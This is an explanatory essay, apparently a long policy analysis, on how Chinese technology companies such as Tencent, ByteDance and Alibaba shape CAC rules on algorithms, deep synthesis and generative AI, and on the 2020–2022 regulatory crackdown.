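# How much Chinese technology companies shape party-state policy on AI oversight

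## How China makes AI rules and where companies can have a say

China's large technology companies build most of the country's AI systems, and the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, decides what those systems may do. Since 2021 the government has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, chatbots, and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies comment on drafts of these rules, send engineers to the committees that write technical standards, and explain their products to officials who often know less about them. Those officials can also block an app, delay a product launch or fine the company. People who study Chinese politics disagree about how much the companies shape the rules.

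The 2023 rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, show the disagreement most clearly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft in April and a revised version in July. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls the July version "significantly less restrictive". Companies had taken part in a lively debate over the draft and may have helped bring about the change. But the state had only just finished a two-year campaign of fines and investigations against the same industry, and it would be odd if companies could suddenly dictate terms. Perhaps China's leaders simply decided, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that strict rules would do the country too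 much harm.

The question also matters for diplomacy, because an AI treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres and laboratories. A routine inspection is a visit provided for by treaty to a site the host state has declared, and it is not prompted by an accusation of cheating. International inspectors make such visits to civilian chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Inspection terms are the treaty clauses that set which sites a state declares, how much notice inspectors give, what they may see and how the site protects its secrets.

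### The regulators and the companies

The CAC, created in 2014, is both a party body and a government agency. Its central job has always been controlling online content, and it began regulating AI because it worried about what algorithms would show people and what chatbots would tell them. It has written and enforced most of China's binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party commission that Xi Jinping, China's leader, used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls this "a quite direct line to real power". TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is under the CAC. A CAC rule may require only that a model be safe, while TC260's standards specify the tests it must pass.

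The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, is responsible for economic growth. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs runs a working group to do this, but he cannot confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations, which is the visible sign of this role. It has ties to the senior economic officials above it, especially He Lifeng, a vice premier who once headed the agency and now runs the office of the party's financial and economic commission.

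The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supports industrial uses of AI and co-signs CAC rules. It also does much of the technical work behind those rules, largely through a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and trade talks. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote much of the early AI policy but has had less to do with domestic rules since 2023, when it became the office of a new party commission on science and technology. Party commissions give political direction and approval but rarely get into the details of what a company must file or test. Companies deal with ministries on those details.

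These bodies have different priorities, which probably helps the companies. CAC officials get into trouble if a chatbot insults the party, while officials at the NDRC or MIIT have more reason to worry about a weak AI industry. A company that fails to persuade the CAC may therefore find support at another agency. In 2023 the state shifted some power toward the economic agencies by creating a National Data Administration under the NDRC to put data to economic use. The new agency took over part of a field that the CAC had led. Sheehan warns that outsiders can't see these turf wars clearly and that parts of his own account are informed speculation.

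The companies differ as much as the ministries do, and they often don't share a single preference. Alibaba runs online shopping and cloud computing businesses and develops the Qwen family of models. Tencent owns WeChat, the app much of China uses for messaging and payments, along with a large games and media business. ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. Baidu built its business on a search engine. Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and the most important Chinese AI chips, so export controls affect it in a way that content rules do not. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which grew out of Tsinghua University, are much younger and concentrate on building models. A rule that Tencent can easily follow could put a small developer out of business, and a chip policy that hurts Alibaba may help Huawei.

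### From a public worry to a binding rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel of four layers. The first, "real-world roots", consists of the events that create a demand for regulation, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, and the economic conditions that limit what a rule may cost. The second is Xi Jinping and party ideology, which determine what counts as a problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists, AI scientists and corporate lobbyists argue about solutions. In the fourth, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into legal text. A proposal can move back and forth among the layers several times.

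Sheehan found no sign that Xi micromanaged the AI rules up to 2023, although outsiders often assume he decides everything. Xi does step into some matters personally, and in 2020 he decided to cancel the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. But state media had not described him as directing the AI rules, and their provisions lacked the hard-line character of his usual interventions. Many provisions could be traced to particular academics or think tanks. Because the field was new and technical, ministries and state-owned firms had not yet spent decades defending positions in it, which left unusual room for argument. Still, nobody in the debate can propose a policy that contradicts Xi's stated wishes.

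Companies lobby while policy ideas are being debated, but they can also affect a rule before that stage, without asking for anything. Their products create the problems that regulators notice, and their growth is one of the conditions that officials weigh.

The bureaucratic stage has a fairly regular order. In Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a CAC rule moves through these steps, though not every rule follows them exactly:

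1. A bureau within the CAC writes a draft, usually with help from outside experts, and circulates it to the agency's other bureaus.
2. The CAC sends the draft to the other ministries and agencies with a stake in it.
3. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from experts, companies and ordinary citizens.
4. The CAC revises the text, sends it round the ministries once more and publishes the final rule, often with several of them as co-signatories.

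In 2021, the rule on recommendation algorithms went from published draft to signature in about four months. The next rule, on synthetic media, took ten months.

By the time the public sees a draft, it has been through two rounds of internal consultation. Ministries have bargained over the topic, definitions and main duties, and these are in place. Public comments can still get a clause removed or softened, but a company that wants to change the whole approach has to reach the drafters earlier. It may get another chance in the last round if MIIT or the NDRC takes up its complaint. Chinese regulators also tend to issue a rule quickly and patch it with another later, so a company that fails to change one rule may get a hearing on the next.

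### The routes open to companies

Written comments are the most open way for companies to influence the rules, but they are among the hardest to study because the CAC does not routinely publish them. Readers can compare a draft with the final text, but they usually cannot tell who asked for which change.

Drafting groups give companies earlier access. The CAC knows a lot about controlling content but less about AI engineering, so it relies on outsiders. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, according to Sheehan, and it asks some of them to write parts of the text. Sometimes the agency sets up a formal "expert drafting small group", and sometimes the head of the responsible bureau calls on people they already know. The experts come from universities, think tanks and industry. Many of them talk regularly with companies, which gives a firm indirect access even when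 none of its own staff are writing the text.

Standards committees and industry alliances handle more technical questions. Standards specify details such as how much objectionable material a training dataset may contain, and a small change in a threshold can decide whether a product is workable. Companies have the data and test results needed to set these thresholds. Several ministries set up the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) in 2017, and CAICT leads it in practice. It brings together private companies, state-owned firms, universities and officials, and its committees write voluntary pledges, evaluations and certificates. Sheehan notes that a certificate does not give a company full legal protection but does offer an early sense of where regulation is heading.

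A seat in China's legislature gives a company founder little direct power over AI rules. The National People's Congress (NPC) has nearly 3,000 deputies. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, from a website that tracks the legislature, accept the label "rubber stamp" for the full body, which has never voted down a measure put before it. Its Standing Committee of around 170 members passes the vast majority of national laws and ratifies treaties, but almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the CAC and the ministries and did not need the committee's vote. A seat does give a founder standing, a platform for proposals and contact with powerful people. So does a seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members submit policy proposals. Pony Ma of Tencent sat in the legislature and Robin Li of Baidu in the advisory body until 2023. An AI treaty would have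 to pass the Standing Committee, but negotiators would have settled the inspection terms long before then.

Companies and officials also meet privately, and these meetings leave the least evidence. Officials summon companies to warn them, and companies ask to see officials about problems with a filing. The Wall Street Journal reported on one meeting between CAC officials and ByteDance representatives about the company's algorithms. In the account that Sheehan cites, the officials showed "little understanding of the technical details", so the representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Explaining the technology to officials in this way gives a company some power over what they think is possible, but nothing in the account shows that ByteDance used that power to win a concession.

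### The state's holds on the companies

The state also influences AI companies, most directly by controlling whether they may operate. Since 2022 companies have had to file details of certain algorithms in a CAC registry, including the training datasets and a security self-assessment. Legally this is only a registration, but Sheehan reports that from 2023 regulators treated it much like a licence for generative AI and withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. A company waiting for acceptance has good reason to keep its criticism polite. The CAC publishes only a fraction of each filing, partly to protect trade secrets, so regulators see much that the companies' rivals do not.

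The party also has leverage over companies through the party organisations inside them. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with three or more party members, which includes every large technology firm. A party committee can pass political expectations to management and report back on how the firm responds. Its effect on business decisions varies, and outsiders can rarely tell how large it is.

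The state has also bought very small stakes, often called golden shares, that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. A board seat lets officials learn a company's plans early and influence its content. In principle it also gives the company a regular way to communicate with the state, but the state chose the arrangement and has more power in it.

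A more general weakness of private business in China underlies all this. Georgetown University's *How Businesses in China Serve the State*, a summary of a book on the subject, attributes it to the state's inability to credibly promise to respect business autonomy. The party must stop any firm from becoming too powerful, so it will not bind itself to such a promise, and officials remain free to use firms as political tools. On this view, a company may repeatedly get what it asks for and still have no protection when its wishes differ from the leadership's.

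### What researchers have measured

Business lobbying in China is much older than AI regulation. For *The Business of Lobbying in China*, the political scientist Scott Kennedy (2009) drew on more than 300 interviews with executives, business association staff and officials to compare the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. He found companies setting the agenda, proposing alternatives and pressing for the outcomes they wanted on taxes, technical standards and intellectual property. Lobbying varied across the three industries even though they faced the same political system. Ownership, firm size, the number of competitors and the level of technology each affected how actively firms lobbied. He concluded that no single model of business-government relations fits China.

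That is good evidence that lobbying can change national economic policy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the interviews predate Xi's rule and the policies were mostly economic, so the party's hold on public opinion was not at stake. Technical standards are the part of AI regulation most like those policies, and also the part where companies have the most to offer.

Other scholars have studied the channels of influence more than the outcomes. Huang, Chen and Heberer (2017), in *From "state control" to "business lobbying"*, object to treating all ties between officials and entrepreneurs as informal collusion, and examine the official institutions through which private entrepreneurs lobby. Wang (2023) points out that most research on Chinese lobbying has concentrated on big businesses and national policy, and studies private business associations instead. These associations lobby through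 reports, events and seats in local legislatures. They also help the party set up cells in private firms, which does the state a favour and gives the associations a way to be heard. Firms that are important to a local economy can usually go straight to officials, while smaller ones depend on associations or a larger firm's support.

The best-known estimates of what a seat in the National People's Congress (NPC) is worth to a company come from *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (Truex 2014). Rory Truex, then at Yale University, found that more than 500 NPC deputies were chief executives of companies. Because companies whose chief executives get into the legislature are not typical, he used entropy balancing, which weights the comparison companies so that, as a group, they resemble the represented ones on financial measures from before the 2008 to 2012 congress. He then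 followed both groups over time, using a statistical model that removes fixed differences between companies. A seat was associated with an extra 1.5 percentage points in returns and an extra 3 to 4 percentage points in operating profit margin in a given year.

Those effects are large, but Truex measured gains to firms, which are separate from influence over policy. His further evidence pointed mainly to a "reputation boost", and not necessarily to any formal influence over policy. Banks, customers and investors take a seat as a sign that a firm is in good standing, so the firm can earn more without any rule changing. Comparing firms with and without seats could also miss real influence. If Tencent persuaded the CAC to drop a costly duty from an AI rule, Alibaba and Baidu would gain as well, and the comparison would show little or nothing.

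### How to tell influence from coincidence

Influence here means a change in a rule or decision that would not have happened without something the companies did or said. Companies can influence policy by lobbying for outcomes they prefer, or by providing expertise, when officials ask how a system works and build a rule around the answer. Expertise need not be self-serving, even when it benefits the company. For example, engineers who tell the CAC that no language model can guarantee true answers are right, and their advice also helps their employer avoid a requirement it could not meet.

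Companies also have structural weight because the state needs growth, jobs and technology from them, and this works even when they say nothing. An official who softens a rule because China is behind the United States in AI may never have read a company's comments. The companies benefit, but they have not influenced anyone in the sense above. Structural weight lasts only as long as the leadership wants what the companies produce, and it protects an industry without giving any single company control over the details. In treaty talks, it could lead Chinese negotiators to guard company secrets even if no company asked them to.

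A convincing case that companies influenced a rule requires a comment, report or speech from before the decision that states what they wanted. Without one, it is too easy to look at the finished rule and assume that business wanted it. The public request may be milder than the real one, because firms that depend on official goodwill tend to ask for things they expect to get. The change must also match the request, and a closer match is stronger evidence. A general softening has many possible causes, but an unusual term or precise threshold that a company proposed first is much harder to attribute to something else.

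Chinese AI rules can change for many reasons other than company influence, including another ministry's demands, scholars' advice, public anger, a new priority among top leaders, or a requirement that was technically impossible to meet. After public consultation on the draft 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, for example, the CAC added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which went against the companies' interests. Sheehan attributes the ban to the market regulator, which had joined as a co-signatory and was pursuing the big platforms at the time.

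The cases that companies lost matter as much as the ones they won, because softened rules alone would suggest that business runs Chinese AI policy, and fines alone would suggest that it has no voice. Losses also help to explain why companies succeed when they do. If they get their way only when the leadership already wants faster growth, structural weight explains most of the pattern. If they sometimes win a point that no ministry had an interest in, lobbying or expertise is the better explanation. Some defeats leave no trace because companies do not ask for changes they expect to be refused, so the public record will tend to make them look more successful than they are.

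## 2017 to 2022: companies and critics shape the first algorithm rules

China's first binding rule on algorithms grew out of a dispute over a news app. In 2012 ByteDance launched Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), which used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in the country. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao only matched people with what interested them, whether high-minded or vulgar. He said he did not want the company to promote values and that it did not need an editor-in-chief. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that editors-in-chief mattered even more in an age of algorithms.

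Sheehan recounts how the pressure grew over the next sixteen months. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and hurting creators. In December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its social news feed with one promoting the party's account of events. ByteDance also held a public event at which a senior engineer explained how the algorithm worked. But in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

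Some of the complaints were fair. Toutiao had run misleading medical advertisements, and an employee at another news app told Sheehan that their team added sexual content to feeds whenever user numbers fell. But the party's main objection was political. It had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software choose which stories to feature.

Zhang had said publicly that he wanted to run a neutral platform, but the state refused to allow it. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms later made the *People's Daily* position binding. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published an English translation of the final text as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 11 requires platforms to set up manual intervention and to show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages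 and lists of hot topics. Article 13, which the CAC added after it published the draft, requires news services that use recommendation algorithms to hold a news permit. In its official explanation of the rule, published in translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the CAC puts ideological security ahead of social fairness and users' rights.

### Face-swapping and the first hurried rules

The rule on synthetic media began with a worry about face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one famous actress's face with another's. Within two months a legislative subcommittee, which "some ministries" had asked to deal with face-swapping, proposed that the Civil Code ban the use of "information technology fabrication" to violate people's rights over their likeness.

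In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch. Critics worried about privacy and false videos. Before regulators acted, Tencent barred WeChat users from sharing material made with Zao, citing privacy, according to KrASIA's *Changing faces*. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that banned the use of deep learning, the technique behind face-swapping, to create fake news. They also required companies to conspicuously label "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a rushed response to the anger over Zao, since they came two months later and left much of their scope vague.

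In 2019, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) still used the word "deepfake". In the agency's published answers to journalists, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official warned that "deepfakes" and similar technologies could endanger political security and public safety.

### Officials and companies on one committee

The CAC needed to understand these technologies before it could write better rules. In early 2019 it asked the AIIA, the industry alliance, to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee, which CAICT ran with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. For its first year, the committee chose to focus on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and the use of AI to detect illegal content, and it held workshops on these subjects with academics, think tanks and the leading platform companies. Most of what outsiders know about the committee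 comes from a slide deck that the alliance put on its website in 2020.

The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for systems that recommend news or financial products. By 2020 the alliance offered an official evaluation and certificate for news recommendation systems, which companies could use to promote their systems to government buyers.

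The committee began its work on deepfakes in January 2020 by asking companies to describe any software they had for making or detecting deepfakes, and to send in recommendations. It also started drafting tests for detection software and built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos.

Chinese officials call this approach "collaborative governance". The government works through the problems of a new technology with industry associations, companies and consumers rather than simply dictating a policy. It had already used the approach for the sharing economy. Companies had more say from 2015 to 2019, when the CAC left a lot to self-regulation, than from 2020 to 2022, when it took much more control during the wider campaign against internet companies.

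Companies clearly had access to officials through the committee, but it is much less clear that they changed anything. The pledge resembles parts of the 2021 rule, which also covers user choice and positive content. But the CAC had already included both in a December 2019 rule on online content, and the party had little need for companies to suggest positive content. The committee probably mattered more as a place where officials could learn how the technology worked and try out possible requirements.

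In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline for building a law-based society, whose many tasks included making rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan treats this as a success for the CAC, which had made itself the main regulator for both subjects and then got them onto the leadership's list. The outline settled that there would be rules, though companies could still argue about what they should contain.

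### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

Tencent had a lot to lose from a harsh rule on synthetic media because its games, films and streaming platforms could all use AI-generated faces, voices and scenes. If officials thought of this technology mainly as "deepfakes", they might regulate a future business as a type of fraud.

In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute, an in-house policy think tank, published a report on AI-generated content. Its researchers argued that calling all such content "deepfakes" was "amateur and unscientific" and proposed the more neutral "deep synthesis". They described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. They acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and discussed American and European proposals for dealing with them. But they warned governments against rushing to regulate and asked for a tolerant and prudent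 approach.

Tencent kept using the term "deep synthesis". In July 2020 its research institute posted *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020), announcing in the title that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time. Legislators had used the word "fabrication" in the ban they proposed for the code, so Tencent was already applying its own term to existing law. "Deep synthesis" also has its own heading in *腾讯人工智能白皮书* (2020), a white paper on AI in which Tencent recommended "agile and flexible" governance and asked lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic value. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* reported that Tencent had urged regulators to "be prudent" in a new white paper.

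The Central Committee's outline of December 2020 still said "deepfakes", but the draft rules that the CAC published on 28 January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in the title. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) includes the CAC's explanatory note in Chinese. The word "deepfake" appears there only in the note, where the CAC cites the Central Committee's instruction. The final rule, signed on 25 November 2022, kept the term "deep synthesis".

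This is the clearest case of company influence in the early rules. Tencent stated what it wanted twenty months before the draft, and the term was unusual enough to trace. Sheehan found that it had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. He wrote in 2023 that Tencent had "managed to introduce and popularize" it, but in his 2024 paper he was less certain how it reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed the CAC to use the term, or it may have spread through policy circles until the drafters picked it up. Either would count as influence, because the drafters would be unlikely to have had the term without Tencent.

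According to the CAC's note, the drafters visited companies, research institutes and universities to study the technology and its uses. They then held seminars on the legal text with technical and legal experts. The note mentions only research institutes and universities as taking part in these. Companies may also have joined the seminars, but the documented contact came while officials were still learning about the subject.

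Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired by encouraging a milder rule with a much wider reach. Officials had mostly used "deepfakes" to mean face-swapping. Under the new name, Tencent had written about many kinds of AI-generated content to show how useful the technology could be, and the rule covered them: text, speech, music, image repair and virtual scenes as well as faces.

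The CAC might have written a broad rule anyway. Its 2019 answers to journalists had already grouped deep learning with virtual reality, as the definition of deep synthesis does. Its August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, published five months before the deep synthesis draft, covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms. Tencent's report came before both drafts and could have affected both, but the evidence that it influenced the deep synthesis rule's scope is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the name.

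The term "deep synthesis" did not remain standard for long. The Cyberspace Administration of China's later labelling measures, in *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), rely on the deep synthesis rule to determine what needs a visible label, but use the term "AI-generated synthetic content" for the material.

### What the final synthetic media rule changed

The public had until 28 February 2022 to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis*. The CAC then spent nine months revising it. The final text is in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Several duties became lighter:

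| Subject | Draft of January 2022 | Final rule of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | Providers must label all content from a broad list of services | Providers must label content from these services if it might confuse or mislead the public |
| Filing with the CAC | Every provider must file | Providers must file if their service can affect public opinion or mobilise people; technical suppliers file on similar terms |
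| Technical suppliers | The same duties as companies that serve the public | A separate category with fewer duties |
| Tracing content | Providers must be able to recognise and trace content made with their service | Providers must add unobtrusive marks and keep logs, with no explicit duty to trace |
| Fines | The rule sets its own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Officials use the penalties in other laws |

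The label change was probably the most valuable to companies. The draft would have required a game studio to label AI-generated scenery, but under the final rule the studio could argue that the scenery needed no label because no player would mistake it for something real.

Other changes made the rule stricter. The final text added an explicit ban on fake news and forbade anyone to remove or hide the required labels. It also allowed officials to ask a service to stop registering new users if they found a large security risk. By then, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security had joined as co-signatories, and they may have wanted quite different things.

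The lighter duties fit Tencent's general call for tolerance, but Sheehan does not describe Tencent proposing the "confuse or mislead" test. Companies may well have asked for it in their comments. MIIT may also have asked for it, or the CAC may have realised that it could not enforce labels on every retouched photograph.

### Delivery workers and Article 20

The companies' critics had much more influence on Article 20 of the recommendation rule. It requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' legal rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards. These duties have little to do with the CAC's usual job of controlling online content.

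By 2020 about six million people delivered food in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set deadlines and calculated the pay for each trip. As the companies competed, they cut both delivery times and riders' pay close to the minimum. Sun Ping and other sociologists had surveyed the riders for years and studied how the apps managed them. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew heavily on their research for a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which described riders running red lights and dying in traffic as they tried to meet deadlines.

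The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan offered eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators dismissed these changes as cosmetic because they shifted the burden onto customers, and state media joined in the criticism.

In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told the platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm".

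The CAC published its draft recommendation rule in August. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), Article 17 is an early version of the final rule's Article 20, although Sheehan at one point lists Article 20 among the changes made after the draft. Article 17 requires companies to improve their dispatch algorithms and protect workers' rights. The final version added specific references to pay and rest, so the clause became somewhat firmer during the months when companies could object to it.

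Advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the public anger had led to the worker protections. Their account is more direct than any evidence in the Tencent case, where nobody involved in the drafting has explained how the new term got in. Xi's "common prosperity" drive to narrow the wealth gap also helped, because it gave officials good reason to side with poorly paid workers against rich platforms.

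The state accepted a complaint from scholars and journalists but gave the delivery workers it concerned far less freedom to make the case themselves. Police often detained strike leaders, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser.

The clause affected the companies, even though it was vague and set no fine of its own. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that its system calculates four estimates of delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not try to measure whether riders' lives improved, and the anecdotal evidence he cites suggests that their work remained hard and insecure.

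### The market regulator and the other late changes

The market regulator probably contributed the same rule's ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which was not entirely new either. The draft had already prohibited "improper competition" and "self-preferencing", meaning a platform favouring its own products over rivals'. The final version put competition in a separate article, Article 15, which also banned monopolistic acts and unreasonable restrictions on other internet companies. DigiChina's list of changes and Sheehan both link the article to the market regulator's arrival. But the final text dropped the term "self-preferencing", removing an explicit ban that large platforms had reason to dislike.

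The other revisions also loosened some rules and tightened others. The CAC dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that platforms attach to people to personalise their feeds. It also dropped a duty to keep logs for at least six months, and encouraged platforms to make rankings more transparent instead of requiring it. But it added protections for elderly users and raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $16,000), which is still negligible for a large platform.

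Any of the edits that softened the rules could have come from a company lobbyist or from one of the four agencies that had to agree on the final text.

### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rule also created the algorithm registry, which proved more important than most of its other provisions. The idea came from experts, not the companies. In 2016 a student died after receiving bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, then proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm, because neither the public nor regulators could tell whether the company had tampered with results for money. During the CAC's consultations on the 2021 rule, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its own agencies, and China applied a similar idea to private companies.

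Companies must file their algorithms with the CAC if the algorithms have "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching a service, they must submit their name, the algorithm's type and use, a self-assessment report and the information they plan to publish. If the submission is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display on its website or app.

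The CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022. The public versions contained only a simple description of each algorithm, but the registry's user manual shows that officials asked for more. Companies had to list both the open-source datasets and the ones they had built themselves, and disclose whether the data contained biometric or identity information. The manual does not specify what belongs in the self-assessment. Sheehan thinks companies probably modelled it on a 2018 CAC document about security assessments for internet services.

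At first, many companies did not know which products they had to register, and the first batch of registrations ranged from search filters to apps recommending parenting tips. Officials also struggled to understand the technology, and ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors.

The filing system left regulators dependent on companies for information, since the companies write the self-assessments and describe their own training data. Under Article 28, they must also provide "necessary" technical and data support during inspections. A company's engineers therefore have some control over what an inspector understands, but Article 33 allows the CAC to cancel a filing based on false information and, in serious cases, to fine the company and order it to suspend updates.

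Article 29 of the rule also forbids anyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection from disclosing or selling commercial secrets they learn there. The August 2021 draft already contained this protection, so companies did not have to win it during the public consultation.

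## 2020 to 2022: the crackdown and Jack Ma's sidelining

In October 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was days away from raising about $35 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, was China's most famous businessman and had belonged to the Communist Party since the 1980s. On 24 October he spoke in front of some of the country's top regulators at the Bund Summit, a financial conference in Shanghai. Ma accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and called for a credit system based on big data, like the one Ant used. He also called the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, a "club for the elderly".

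The speech was part of a years-long dispute. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, might have to rescue banks if the loans they made through Ant went bad. It had been drafting stricter rules for financial technology companies since 2018, and in September 2020 it indicated that it would regulate Ant as a financial holding company. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reads the speech as Ma's last attempt to lobby against those rules.

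It failed within ten days. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank published three commentaries rebutting Ma's arguments. On 31 October a State Council committee led by Liu He, the vice premier in charge of the economy, decided that all companies doing similar financial business should face the same regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives. They also published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Banks had been funding almost 98 percent of Ant's loans. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing. It cited only changes in the regulatory environment, as Chen and Frost reported in *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (2020).

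### The campaign spreads

In December 2020 the Politburo, the party's top policy-making body, made strengthening antitrust regulation and preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital" priorities. On 24 December the market regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to choose between its platform and its rivals'. Alibaba's competitor JD.com had complained about this practice in 2015, but the regulator did not open an antitrust case at the time. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 percent on the next trading day, reducing the company's market value by over $100 billion.

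On 10 April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). The previous record, a fine on the American chipmaker Qualcomm in 2015, was a third as large. The investigation took under four months, while earlier cases of this kind could last years. The regulator and other agencies then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar practices. The regulator also investigated the delivery company Meituan and fined it in October, bringing the two companies' fines to $3.3 billion.

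The CAC reportedly urged the ride-hailing company Didi to postpone its New York listing and carry out a thorough cybersecurity review. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC announced an investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. American regulators were pressing Chinese companies for their audit papers at the time, and Chinese officials worried about what data might go with them. Zhang thinks the CAC timed the announcement to damage Didi's reputation in retaliation. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it more than 8 billion yuan, according to The China Project's *The tech crackdown is officially over*.

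Tutoring companies lost most of their business. On 24 July 2021 the party and the State Council banned companies from teaching school subjects to children for profit, raising money for such teaching on the stock market, and holding these classes at weekends or during holidays. The leadership wanted to reduce the pressure on pupils and the cost to parents. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people that year.

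Game companies had a little more warning. On 3 August 2021 a state-run newspaper called online games "spiritual opium". Tencent announced the same day that it would cut children's playing time to one hour on ordinary days and two hours on holidays, though no one had ordered it to. On 30 August the games regulator imposed a much stricter limit, allowing people under 18 to play online only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

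### Apologies, donations and restructuring

None of the large companies fought the regulators in public. Alibaba accepted its fine "with sincerity" and said it reflected the regulators' "thoughtful and normative expectations" (Caixin, *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling*, 2021). It promised to spend billions of dollars on lowering merchants' costs, which the law did not require but the regulator had asked for in separate guidance. All 34 companies that regulators had summoned published promises to obey the law.

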